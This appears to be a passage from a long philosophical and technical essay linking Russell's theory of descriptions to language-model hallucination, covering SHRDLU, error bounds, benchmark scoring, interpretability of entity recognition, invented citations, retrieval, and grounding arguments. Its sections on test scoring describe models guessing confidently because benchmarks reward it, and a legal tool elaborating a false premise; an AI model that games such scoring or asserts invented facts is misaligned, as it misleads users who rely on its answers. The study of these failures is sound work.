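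SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, answered typed questions and carried out instructions about blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table. Its database recorded the shape, color, size and position of every object, and which objects supported which. The program turned each phrase into a search of this database. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", it looked for a red block with equal sides, then for a pyramid, and then checked whether the block supported it. If a step failed, it went back and tried another object.

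When SHRDLU read the word "the", it searched for a single object. The scene contained three pyramids when the user told it to grasp "the pyramid", so it printed that it didn't understand which pyramid the user meant. A few lines later it accepted the same phrase, because it had just mentioned one particular pyramid. It dealt with incomplete descriptions by keeping track of what had come up in the conversation.

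SHRDLU could also handle descriptions that nothing fitted. In Winograd's demonstration, the user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and asked whether there were any. The program searched and answered no. The user then told it to build one, and it did. Later the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, though it had never dropped that block. SHRDLU found no such event in its record of past actions and printed "I can't explain a non-existent event".

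The program both interpreted and produced descriptions. It would normally have called one of its blocks "a big green cube", but when the user asked which cube was on the table, it answered "the large green one which supports the red pyramid". In 1995 Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published a simple general method for choosing such descriptions. Their algorithm goes through the target object's properties in a fixed order, such as type, color and size. It keeps each property that rules out at least one other object not yet excluded, and it stops when only the target is left.

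Suppose a table holds four objects.

| Object | Type | Color | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | block | red | large |
| B | block | red | small |
| C | block | green | large |
| D | pyramid | red | small |

If the target is A, "block" rules out D, "red" rules out C and "large" rules out B, so the result is "the large red block". If the target is B, the same steps give "the small red block". "The small block" would have been enough, but the algorithm never goes back to remove a word. Dale and Reiter accepted this because people also include unnecessary words, and because finding the shortest possible description can take a very long time when there are many properties.

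When the algorithm succeeds, both of Russell's conditions hold. At least one thing fits the description, because the algorithm starts from an object and uses only that object's properties. At most one thing fits, because the algorithm stops only when it has ruled out everything else. If the table held a second large red block, the algorithm would run out of properties and fail. But success guarantees the two conditions only for what is in the database. If someone takes block A off a real table without updating the records, the program will still produce "the large red block", and nothing on the table will fit it.

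Because such a program has a definite input, we can also use logic to check its output. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) gives the example of a database entry for a cheap Italian restaurant. "An Italian restaurant" follows from the entry but omits the price. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" adds "veggie", which the entry does not support, and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the entry. The test compares the text with the entry, not with what the restaurant really serves.

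When a language model writes an essay or answers a general question, there is usually no such input to compare the text with. Van Deemter points out that if everything that determines the answer counted as the input, including all the training text, that input would tend to contradict itself, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

### Words first

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that one can produce English-like text without having any objects in mind. He opened a book at random, picked a word, then turned to another page and read until the word came up again. He wrote down the word that followed it and repeated the process with that word. One of his samples contains the phrase "the character of this point", which is a grammatical definite description, though nobody had chosen it to describe anything. Shannon deliberately ignored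 meaning, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of transmitting messages.

Later programs used longer stretches of text. A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its limits with the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". After "out of", a trigram model can use only those two words, so it makes the same prediction for both sentences. If the two openings are equally common, it gets the next word wrong at least half the time. Current models can use all the earlier text and rarely make this kind of mistake.

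Training a model to predict text means reducing its *loss*, which for a text x is −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives x. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives it 0.9. The formula contains no term for whether anything fits the descriptions in the text. A model trained on philosophy papers reduces its loss by learning to predict "The present King of France is bald".

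But the formula does not prevent a model from learning which descriptions denote. News reports describe what the King of Spain did last week, and they contain nothing similar about a King of France. A model that picks up this difference will predict news reports better. So training rewards information about what exists, but only to the extent that it helps predict text.

### A lower limit on errors

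Kalai and colleagues proved that most models that have learned to imitate their training text well would produce some false statements even if they were trained only on true ones. They related producing statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The training text contains only valid statements. The judging task uses an even mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half errors picked at random from E. To use the model as a judge, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, and otherwise reject it. Let c be the proportion of the mixture that this judge gets wrong, and g the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a statement.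 Then

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the total the training source assigns to the same statements.

The proof takes only a few lines. The judge can go wrong in two ways.

- It may accept an error. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of all errors that it accepts is no greater than the probability that the model generates one of them.
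- It may reject a valid statement. The source gives the rejected statements a certain total probability, and the model gives them the same total to within δ. Some of the model's total is on errors. The rest is on valid statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so it cannot exceed |V|/|E|.

Each half of the mixture counts for half of c. Adding the two halves gives 2c ≤ g + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the result.

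For example, each question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". With questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, here 2/364. If the judge gets 15 percent of the mixture wrong and δ is 0.02, then g is at least 0.30 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 27 percent.

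The bound is only informative if δ is small, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. The result therefore applies to a *base model*, which has only learned to imitate text. Later training can change the calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that it is easy to build a system that never makes such errors, by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would imitate ordinary text very poorly.

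### Facts that appear once

Judging validity is harder for some subjects than for others. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to how many facts appear exactly once in the training text.

Suppose a small collection contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einsteins's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three come from obituaries of three different people. Three of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the *singleton rate* is 30 percent. Alan Turing devised a way to use this figure to estimate how much a sample has missed. By that estimate, about 30 percent of further statements from the same source would be about people who are not in the collection. A model that imitates the source will also produce statements about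 such people, and it can only guess their birthdays.

With at least 99 percent probability, the error rate is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, this comes to about 18 percent. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, so the formula guarantees nothing. The limit is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate when N is large.

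This version assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the answer can be written only one way. It also assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text does not meet these conditions, but mistakes in the training data would be more likely to raise the error rate than to lower it.

A description can denote something even when a model is wrong about what it denotes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, but "Adam Kalai's birthday" still denotes a day in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". "Kalai's dissertation" denotes a work from 2001 with a different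 title, so "Kalai's dissertation with the title ChatGPT gave" denotes nothing. Russell observed that one can make a denoting phrase out of any proposition, and if the proposition is false, the phrase can easily be empty.

References to court decisions look like arbitrary facts in this sense. No pattern connects the parties' names to a volume and page number, and many decisions are rarely cited. One would therefore expect a base model to invent references often, and most often for obscure cases.

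The theorem leaves open what makes a statement valid. In an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is anything that the source of the documents may contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. On that definition, a widely repeated legend could count as a fact, and a true statement that nobody had written down would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors. One can class every statement with an empty description as an error, but somebody has to find out which descriptions are empty.

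### What tests reward

Developers train base models further, partly so that they answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 5 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

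OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below show the results per hundred questions, and the last two show the scores those results produce under different rules.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No specific answer | 52 | 1 |
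| Score with no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off for each error | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead under the usual rule, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although their paper prints 2. The model should then give an answer that has an 80 percent chance of being right, which earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, but not one that has a 60 percent chance, which averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

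This would discourage guessing, but it would not by itself reward a model for identifying an empty description. If every question on a test is about something real, a model never gains by answering that there is no such thing. The test also has to include some questions about things that don't exist, and count "there is no such thing" as the right answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models carry some internal information about what they can answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this information in small open models, mainly two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about them. They classed a name as "known" if the model got at least two facts right, and as "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

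At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this list into a small number of components, or *features*, drawn from a large set. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features worked for all four kinds of thing. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and the titles "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" produced the same contrast.

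They then tested the effect of changing the features by asking the smaller Gemma model, in a version trained for conversation, 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the model's ability to use that feature made it decline far less often. When they strengthened the "known" feature in a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the model invented an answer, although it had declined before. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

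The features seem to work partly by controlling how much the model uses the name. Some components in its later layers normally retrieve facts associated with a name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw on the name less. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicted whether an answer would be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank them correctly about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

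Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. By default, the model declines to answer. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates "known answer" features that suppress this default, but an unfamiliar name such as "Michael Batkin" does not. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model replied that Michael Batkin plays chess. They had to push the features well beyond their normal strength to get such effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

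The mechanism also fails without interference. Anthropic found that a name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even when the model has no other information about the person. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the company's own researchers. Asked for a paper by the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Karpathy and the paper both exist, but "Karpathy's paper 'ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks'" is an empty description. The model recognized both names but combined them incorrectly.

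Recognizing a name differs from checking that someone or something bears it, and it can mislead in both directions. Wikidata lists mostly real things, so most of the "unknown" names in the first study probably had bearers. One of them, Anthon, is a small town in Iowa. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and these tended to activate the "unknown" features even though all of them were real. Conversely, a model can recall many facts about Sherlock Holmes, so he would count as known by their test even though he never existed.

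These findings bear on the argument in *Language Without Propositions* (2026) that language models hallucinate because they represent the meanings of words but not propositions. According to the paper, training rewards plausible continuations, so a model that hallucinates is "altogether indifferent" to the world. It proposes building simple propositions into the model's basic representations, in the spirit of logical atomism, a program that Russell developed.

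Some features in the model distinguish likely errors from likely truths to some extent, and some of these change what it prints, so "altogether indifferent" goes too far if it means that nothing in the model makes this distinction. The narrower claim about propositions may still be right, because a signal that facts about a name are available need not represent the proposition that someone bears the name. As the paper acknowledges, representing propositions would not be enough either, because the model would also need a reliable source of information about which ones are true.

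### Questions about things that do not exist

A question can contain an empty description too. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues, takes its title from an example. They studied real search queries that had no answer in the source provided, and found that about 21 percent of these were unanswerable because they presupposed something the source did not support. They proposed that a system should work out what a question presupposes, check it, and explain any failure to the user. Winograd's program had done something similar for its table of blocks, where presuppositions were easy to check.

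Two studies suggest that greater fluency had not solved the problem by 2025. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues wrote 585 patient-style questions, each with a false presupposition about cancer. In the first version of their study, none of the leading models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected the presupposition more than 30 percent of the time. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, some because of a false premise. Training models to reason at length made them 24 percent worse, on average, at recognizing when not to answer. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe only 2025. The presuppositions also went well beyond definite descriptions. A patient may wrongly assume that a cancer is untreatable, for example, without mentioning anything that doesn't exist.

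Working out what a sentence with a description commits its user to is a different skill. "The King of France isn't bald", for example, has two readings. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024), Gaurav Kamath and colleagues tested models on other sentences whose meaning depends on scope. Several models were sensitive to the two readings, and some matched people's preferred reading more than 90 percent of the time. Presuppositions have proved harder in some constructions. In *Let's CONFER* (2025), Azin and colleagues found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had trouble with presuppositions in "if" sentences, the construction von Fintel had used to argue that "the king of France" carries a presupposition.

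Good results on such tests would not show that a system can tell whether a description denotes. Someone who has never heard of France could learn to explain both readings of "The King of France isn't bald" and still have no idea which of them is true. A system could pass tests of scope by mastering English, but to pass tests of false presuppositions it also needs information about the world, so the two kinds of test need to be kept separate.

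### Invented references

References are well suited to measurement because anyone with a library catalog can check whether a cited work exists. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked the 636 works it cited. They found that 55 percent of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4.

In 2025 Linardon and colleagues ran a similar test on the newer GPT-4o, which wrote six reviews of research on mental health. It invented 35 of its 176 references, or about 20 percent. The rate depended heavily on the topic.

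| Topic | References | Invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 | 29% |

Far more has been written about depression than about the other two conditions, so this pattern roughly fits the result about rarely mentioned facts. It does not test that result, though, because GPT-4o is not a base model and nobody counted how often each work appeared in its training data.

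Invented references also get past people who should notice them. In January 2026, GPTZero reported that it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented citations in about 50 of them, or only about 1%. This does not measure how often any model invents references, because it leaves out those that authors corrected before submitting. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells software for detecting AI-written text.

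### Looking before answering

The obvious remedy for all these errors is to let the system look things up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as a model plus a *harness*, an ordinary program that runs the model, calls tools such as a web search, and passes the results back. The model can then request another search or write its answer. The harness can also apply its own rules. For example, it could hold back any sentence that cites a court decision until it has checked in a database that the decision exists.

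Such a system can find the object before describing it, as older systems did. It can search for decisions about the minimum wage, select one from the results and copy its citation. The description then denotes for the same reason that "the large red block" did. Alternatively, the model can write a citation from memory and the harness can check it afterwards. The check has to cover the whole description. For *Bourguignon*, finding that volume 114 has a page 947 would not be enough if the decision on that page involved different parties.

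Failing to find something is weaker evidence than finding it. Suppose a system drafts 100 citations, of which 80 are real and 20 invented, and the database contains 95 percent of real decisions. The search will confirm 76 citations and find no match for 24. Four of those 24 are real, so only about 83 percent of the unmatched citations are invented. SHRDLU did not have this problem because its database listed everything on its table.

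The system must also respond sensibly when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading applies to models with search too. If the search fails and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing is still the best policy.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues measured how much searching helps. They put more than 200 questions to three commercial legal research tools that searched legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a search. These rates include more than invented cases, because an answer also counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support what it said. Magesh and colleagues ran the tests in 2024, so the tools have probably changed.

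That kind of error is possible even when every description denotes. On Russell's analysis, "The decision in this case held that the rule applies" is false if the decision exists but held something else. Once a system has retrieved the decision, however, it again has an input, and one can ask whether the sentence follows from that input, as van Deemter does about the restaurant.

One of the questions from Magesh and colleagues asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 case in which the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Ginsburg had joined the majority, so "Ginsburg's dissent in *Obergefell*" is an empty description. One of the tools did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case. Looking up either Ginsburg or the case would not have revealed the problem, since both are real. The tool needed to check who wrote the four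 dissenting opinions, none of which was by Ginsburg.

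## Acquaintance and what text alone can teach

Russell thought that a person needs acquaintance to understand a description, even without knowing whether it denotes anything. *Acquaintance* is direct awareness of a thing, as opposed to knowing it only as whatever fits a description. At the end of *On Denoting*, he wrote that in every proposition we can apprehend, "all the constituents are really entities with which we have immediate acquaintance". It is hard to see what a language model trained only on text could be acquainted with, so Russell's principle seems to imply that such a model understands no descriptions.

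### The principle of acquaintance

The constituents of a proposition are the things it is made of. On Russell's analysis, the proposition that the father of Charles II was executed does not contain Charles I. It does contain the relation of begetting and the property of having been executed, and anyone who understands it must be acquainted with these. (Nobody now alive is acquainted with Charles II either, so for us his name stands for another description, and the analysis continues until it reaches things we are aware of.)

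Russell's main example was other people's minds. We do not perceive them directly, so we can know that so-and-so has a mind with certain properties, but we cannot know a proposition that contains the mind itself. He thought the same was true of matter as physicists conceive it. "All thinking has to start from acquaintance", he wrote, but he held that we can also think about many things with which we are not acquainted.

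Russell called the principle of acquaintance a "result" of his new theory, which is puzzling because he already held it. Proops (2014), in *Russellian Acquaintance Revisited*, finds its first explicit statement in study notes from 1903, when Russell still believed in denoting concepts. The same notes use the example of "the father of x". We know that every living person has exactly one father, so we know that the phrase denotes someone, but we may have no idea who he is. Wahl (2007), in *"On Denoting" and the Principle of Acquaintance*, concludes that the principle neither led Russell to the theory of descriptions nor follows from that theory in particular, since his earlier theory fitted the principle just as well.

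The three-clause analysis concerns what a sentence means, not what its hearers must be aware of, so one can accept it and reject the principle of acquaintance. But the principle needs some theory of descriptions, because otherwise it would imply that we can't think about anyone we have never met. Proops argues that Russell was opposing a view he found in the psychologist William James, that people can think only about things with which they are or could be acquainted. Russell agreed that thought depends on acquaintance but denied that it is limited to such things.

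In 1981 Jaakko Hintikka argued that the principle of acquaintance committed Russell to quantifiers that range only over objects of acquaintance. Wahl replies that this restriction would make knowledge by description impossible. I can know that exactly one man fathered a stranger only if "exactly one man" covers men I have never met. So on Russell's view a machine that has never encountered a king could still have thoughts about kings, provided it was acquainted with whatever those thoughts are made of.

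Russell developed the distinction in a 1911 paper, *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*. On his account, a person is acquainted with an object if he has a direct cognitive relation to it, and knows it by description if he knows that exactly one thing has a certain property. Russell now stated the principle as a condition on judging. He thought a mind must be acquainted with the things its judgment relates, because we cannot judge without knowing what our judgment is about. Proops notes that the paper uses "about" in two senses. In the strict sense, which the principle needs, a judgment is about only the things it contains. In the looser sense, a judgment that uses the description "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" is about Bismarck.

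### What a text-only model lacks

The argument against a text-only model can be set out in four steps:

1. To understand a proposition, one must be acquainted with all its constituents.
2. A model trained only on text is acquainted with nothing.
3. Any sentence with a description expresses a proposition that has constituents.
4. So such a model understands no sentence with a description.

Step 3 is safe. Even "The King of France is bald" expresses a proposition that contains the property of being bald.

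Step 2 depends on what acquaintance covers. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell's list included *sense-data*, the sounds, patches of color and so on that he thought we perceive directly. It also included things we remember or find by introspection, probably the self, and *universals*, such as whiteness and brotherhood. He thought a person looking at a table is acquainted with some colors and shapes, but knows the table only as the physical object that causes them.

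On Russell's account, people are acquainted with much less than one might expect. He thought that only Bismarck was acquainted with Bismarck. Bismarck's friends were acquainted with sense-data that his body caused, and later generations know him through testimony. Someone who reads about Bismarck today has no more direct contact with him than a language model does. Unlike the model, the reader has seen colors, heard voices and waited for things to happen, and can use those experiences to understand the words.

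Universals are the most doubtful part of step 2. Words in a text come in an order and recur, so a model trained on text receives many instances of one thing coming before another and of two things being the same. It may not need much more to understand "the smallest prime number greater than 100". A model has now constructed an operator that specialists sought for decades, so it would be odd to insist that it cannot understand that phrase. Russell could fairly reply that by acquaintance he meant a kind of awareness, and that neither the instances nor the theorem shows that the model is aware of anything. But then the argument is about whether machines are conscious, and it applies equally to a model with cameras.

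Most philosophers would now reject step 1, at least in Russell's form. Few still believe in sense-data, which Russell had given up by 1921. The principle also makes meaning private, because two people looking at a table have different sense-data and so never have quite the same proposition in mind when they talk about it. Russell accepted this in lectures in 1918, and even said that communication would be impossible if people meant the same things by their words. Finally, the principle requires names like "Bismarck" to be disguised descriptions, the part of his theory that Kripke's objections damaged most.

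People blind from birth are another difficulty. They talk competently about colors, and it seems wrong to say that they don't understand "the red block". A follower of Russell can say that they understand it through a further description, perhaps "the block that has the same color as ripe tomatoes". But if that is allowed, a model could do the same, and the question becomes what acquaintance, if any, its descriptions ultimately rest on. A blind person's may rest on touch, sound and taste.

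In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans defended the weaker principle that to think about a thing, one must know which thing it is. Evans's principle is more plausible, and it doesn't obviously rule out learning from text, because we often learn from books which thing is which.

Still, Russell was right that explanations of words by other words have to end somewhere. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words, a difficulty Harnad called the *symbol grounding problem*. A result from 1928 suggests that adding more definitions would not make the whole network fit the world in only one way.

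### Newman and the three animals

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know only the *structure* of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or the relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out that this would be almost no knowledge. Given any collection with the right number of things, one can define relations among them that have the required pattern by listing which things count as related. So the claim that the world has a certain structure implies only that it contains enough things.

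Russell conceded at once, writing to Newman that his statements had been "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He added that he had not meant to limit our knowledge to structure, because he had always assumed that our perceptions belong to the same space and time as the things that cause them.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later used similar reasoning about language, most famously in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). For example, in a world containing only two cats, Tom and Felix, and a dog, Rex, a language could have a name for each animal and the predicate "is a cat". We could then change what every expression stands for.

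| Expression | Usual assignment | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Felix |
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "is a cat" | Tom and Felix | Felix and Rex |

"Tom is a cat" is still true, because "Tom" now stands for Felix, and "is a cat" now applies to Felix and Rex. "Felix is a cat" is also still true, because "Felix" now stands for Rex. "Rex is a cat" is still false, because "Rex" now stands for Tom, to whom "is a cat" no longer applies.

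This works in general. Let π be any rule that pairs each thing in the world with exactly one thing, leaving none out. If a name stood for a, let it stand for π(a), and if a predicate applied to the things in a collection F, let it apply to the things that π pairs with them, π(F). Then

π(a) is in π(F) if and only if a is in F

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Words for relations work the same way. If "chases" applied to Rex and Tom, in that order, it now applies to Tom and Felix. Sentences with "not", "and" and "every" also keep their truth values, because these depend only on the simpler cases.

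No sentence added to the text would rule out the new assignment, because the words in that sentence would also change what they stand for. For example, "is a cat" now applies to a dog, but if the language also has the predicate "is a dog", that now applies to Tom, so "Felix is a cat and not a dog" remains true as well.

In this example, "the animal that is not a cat" denotes Rex on the usual assignment and Tom on the new one, while "the cat other than Tom and Felix" denotes nothing on either. Reassignment can change which object a description denotes but never whether it denotes one, because the sentences stating that such an object exists and is unique keep their truth values. A complete and true text would therefore establish that France has no king, even if it left open what "France" stands for.

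The physicist Jochen Szangolies has used Newman's point against language models. Text gives a model only relations among words, and many different collections of things can fit the same pattern of relations. On this argument, even a model that learned the pattern perfectly would have nothing to connect "cat" with cats.

One reply is that causes rule out the strange assignments. "Tom" stands for Tom because people met Tom, not Felix, and began to call him that. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. "Causes" is another word, and one can reassign it along with the rest, so that the sentence "'Tom' stands for the animal that caused people to use the name" comes out true on the wrong assignment too. David Lewis objected in 1984 that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. It requires that the causal connections actually exist for an assignment to be correct, whatever anyone says about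 them, and doesn't merely add a sentence about causes to the text. Lewis seems to be right. A map shows Vienna because someone surveyed Vienna, and it would still show Vienna without a caption explaining that.

Lewis put more weight on *naturalness*. He thought a correct assignment matches predicates with natural kinds as far as possible. Cats form a natural kind, for example, but a collection of one cat and one dog does not. Putnam was unconvinced and compared Lewis's view to believing in objects that identify themselves.

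Putnam's argument also applies to people, since anyone's words can be reassigned in this way. If it shows that a model's words stand for nothing definite, it shows the same about ours. To use it against models alone, one has to say what fixes human reference and why models lack it. Russell's answer to Newman suggests acquaintance. If causal connections are enough, the argument is much less of a threat to the claim that models' words refer, because models learn from text written by people who had met cats. The example of the three animals shows that the pattern in a text does not fix what its words stand for, but it leaves open whether a model is connected with the world in some other way.

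### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, respond that meaning depends less on reference than this debate assumes. They argue that a word's meaning lies mostly in its *conceptual role*, which is how its concept relates to others. Most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration can't say much about what force ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them. Similarly, a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. We can recognize all these as stamps without having encountered every kind, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

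Piantadosi and Hill also use an empty description, "the king of San Francisco." No such king exists, but we can still work out that he would live in the Presidio, a grand park. They count reference as just one aspect of conceptual role, and think reference matters for some concepts and not for others. On this view, whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which can't be determined from its training data and design.

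Russell would have agreed that "the king of San Francisco" is meaningful even though it denotes no one. But on his theory the phrase is intelligible because of the words in it, and those could each need some connection with real kings and a real city. The example therefore does not show that words can have meaning without any connection to the world. Single words such as "justice" and "wit", which Piantadosi and Hill also mention, are better evidence for their view.

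They go further and claim that someone with the right relationships between concepts can determine what a word refers to. Newman showed that this is false if any relation at all may count. But the color research they cite suggests that it may be nearly true of some subjects. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained only on text had arranged color words much as people arrange colors by similarity. Patel and Pavlick found that models given a few examples linking words to actual colors could then match other color words to their colors.

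A few examples may be enough because human color space is asymmetric. People can distinguish more shades in some regions than in others, so few rearrangements of the colors preserve all the similarities. One can still swap the referents of "red" and "pale green", but only if "similar" refers to some contrived relation instead of similarity. This gives Lewis's appeal to naturalness some practical support. If the relations must be real rather than contrived, their pattern rules out most assignments and a few links to the world can rule out the rest, but a text-only model still needs a source for those links.

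### How much of the pattern text can teach

Even the pattern may be hard to learn. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues asked whether a learner could work out from text alone which expressions have the same denotation. They let the learner ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context. This is more help than ordinary text gives, since text includes only some of these equalities, such as a statement in a program that two expressions have the same value, or in a book that Scott is the author of *Waverley*.

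A language is *strongly transparent* if each of its expressions has the same denotation wherever it occurs. For such a language, the learner can always give two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same denotation. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and represents each expression by the earliest one that is equal to it. In arithmetic, "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" would both be represented by "4".

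The learner ends up with the numeral "4", not the number. It has learned which expressions denote the same thing but not what they denote, and reassigning their denotations, as with the three animals, would not change its results.

If denotation can vary with context, there is no longer any guarantee. The proof uses a family of artificial languages that differ only in a hidden number. Roughly, two expressions are equal in every context up to that number and differ after it, or else they never differ. The learner can check any number of contexts, but it has to stop eventually, and the difference may come later. So no program works for the whole family. This doesn't show that a learner would do badly with English, but English is certainly not transparent, since the denotation of "the president" depends on where and when someone uses it.

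The puzzle about George IV involves a related dependence on context. Zhaofeng Wu, Merrill and colleagues studied both kinds of dependence in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2023). They first trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas. The models learned which formulas were equivalent when each formula had a fixed value, and did worse when the value depended on context. The researchers then tested GPT-2 and BERT on English sentences where two names for the same thing, such as Superman and Clark Kent, can be swapped in some contexts but not in others. Neither model reliably represented the difference. Both models date from 2018 or 2019, so this result is very weak evidence about current systems, although the theorem from 2021 applies to any learner.

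Later work by Merrill and others was more encouraging about entailment. In 2022 he, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen argued that if writers avoid redundancy, a perfect model of their text would contain enough information to work out which sentences entail which. After "I have two cats", for example, a writer will rarely add "I have a cat", because it is already implied. A 2024 study found that entailments could be recovered from real models well above chance, but with the test reversed. Entailed sentences were *more* likely to follow, perhaps because people repeat themselves when they explain things. So a model can learn from text alone that "The King of France is bald" implies that France has a king, at least on Russell's theory, but this implication doesn't establish whether France has one.

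### How an internal state could be about something

The most detailed case that text-only models can refer to things is *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2023. It argues that the lists of numbers inside a model can be about dogs or uranium, regardless of how people interpret them, if they meet two conditions. An internal state must carry information about a thing through a causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

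Biology provides the model for the second condition. Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't its function. Some neurons in the visual system do have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favored animals whose neurons responded to edges. A neuron that fires when there is no edge therefore misrepresents something, whereas smoke without fire does not.

The condition about information is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but they can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in the chain that passes on such information, since people with experience of the world wrote its training text. They acknowledge that people have direct contact with many other things, while a text-only model depends on others for everything.

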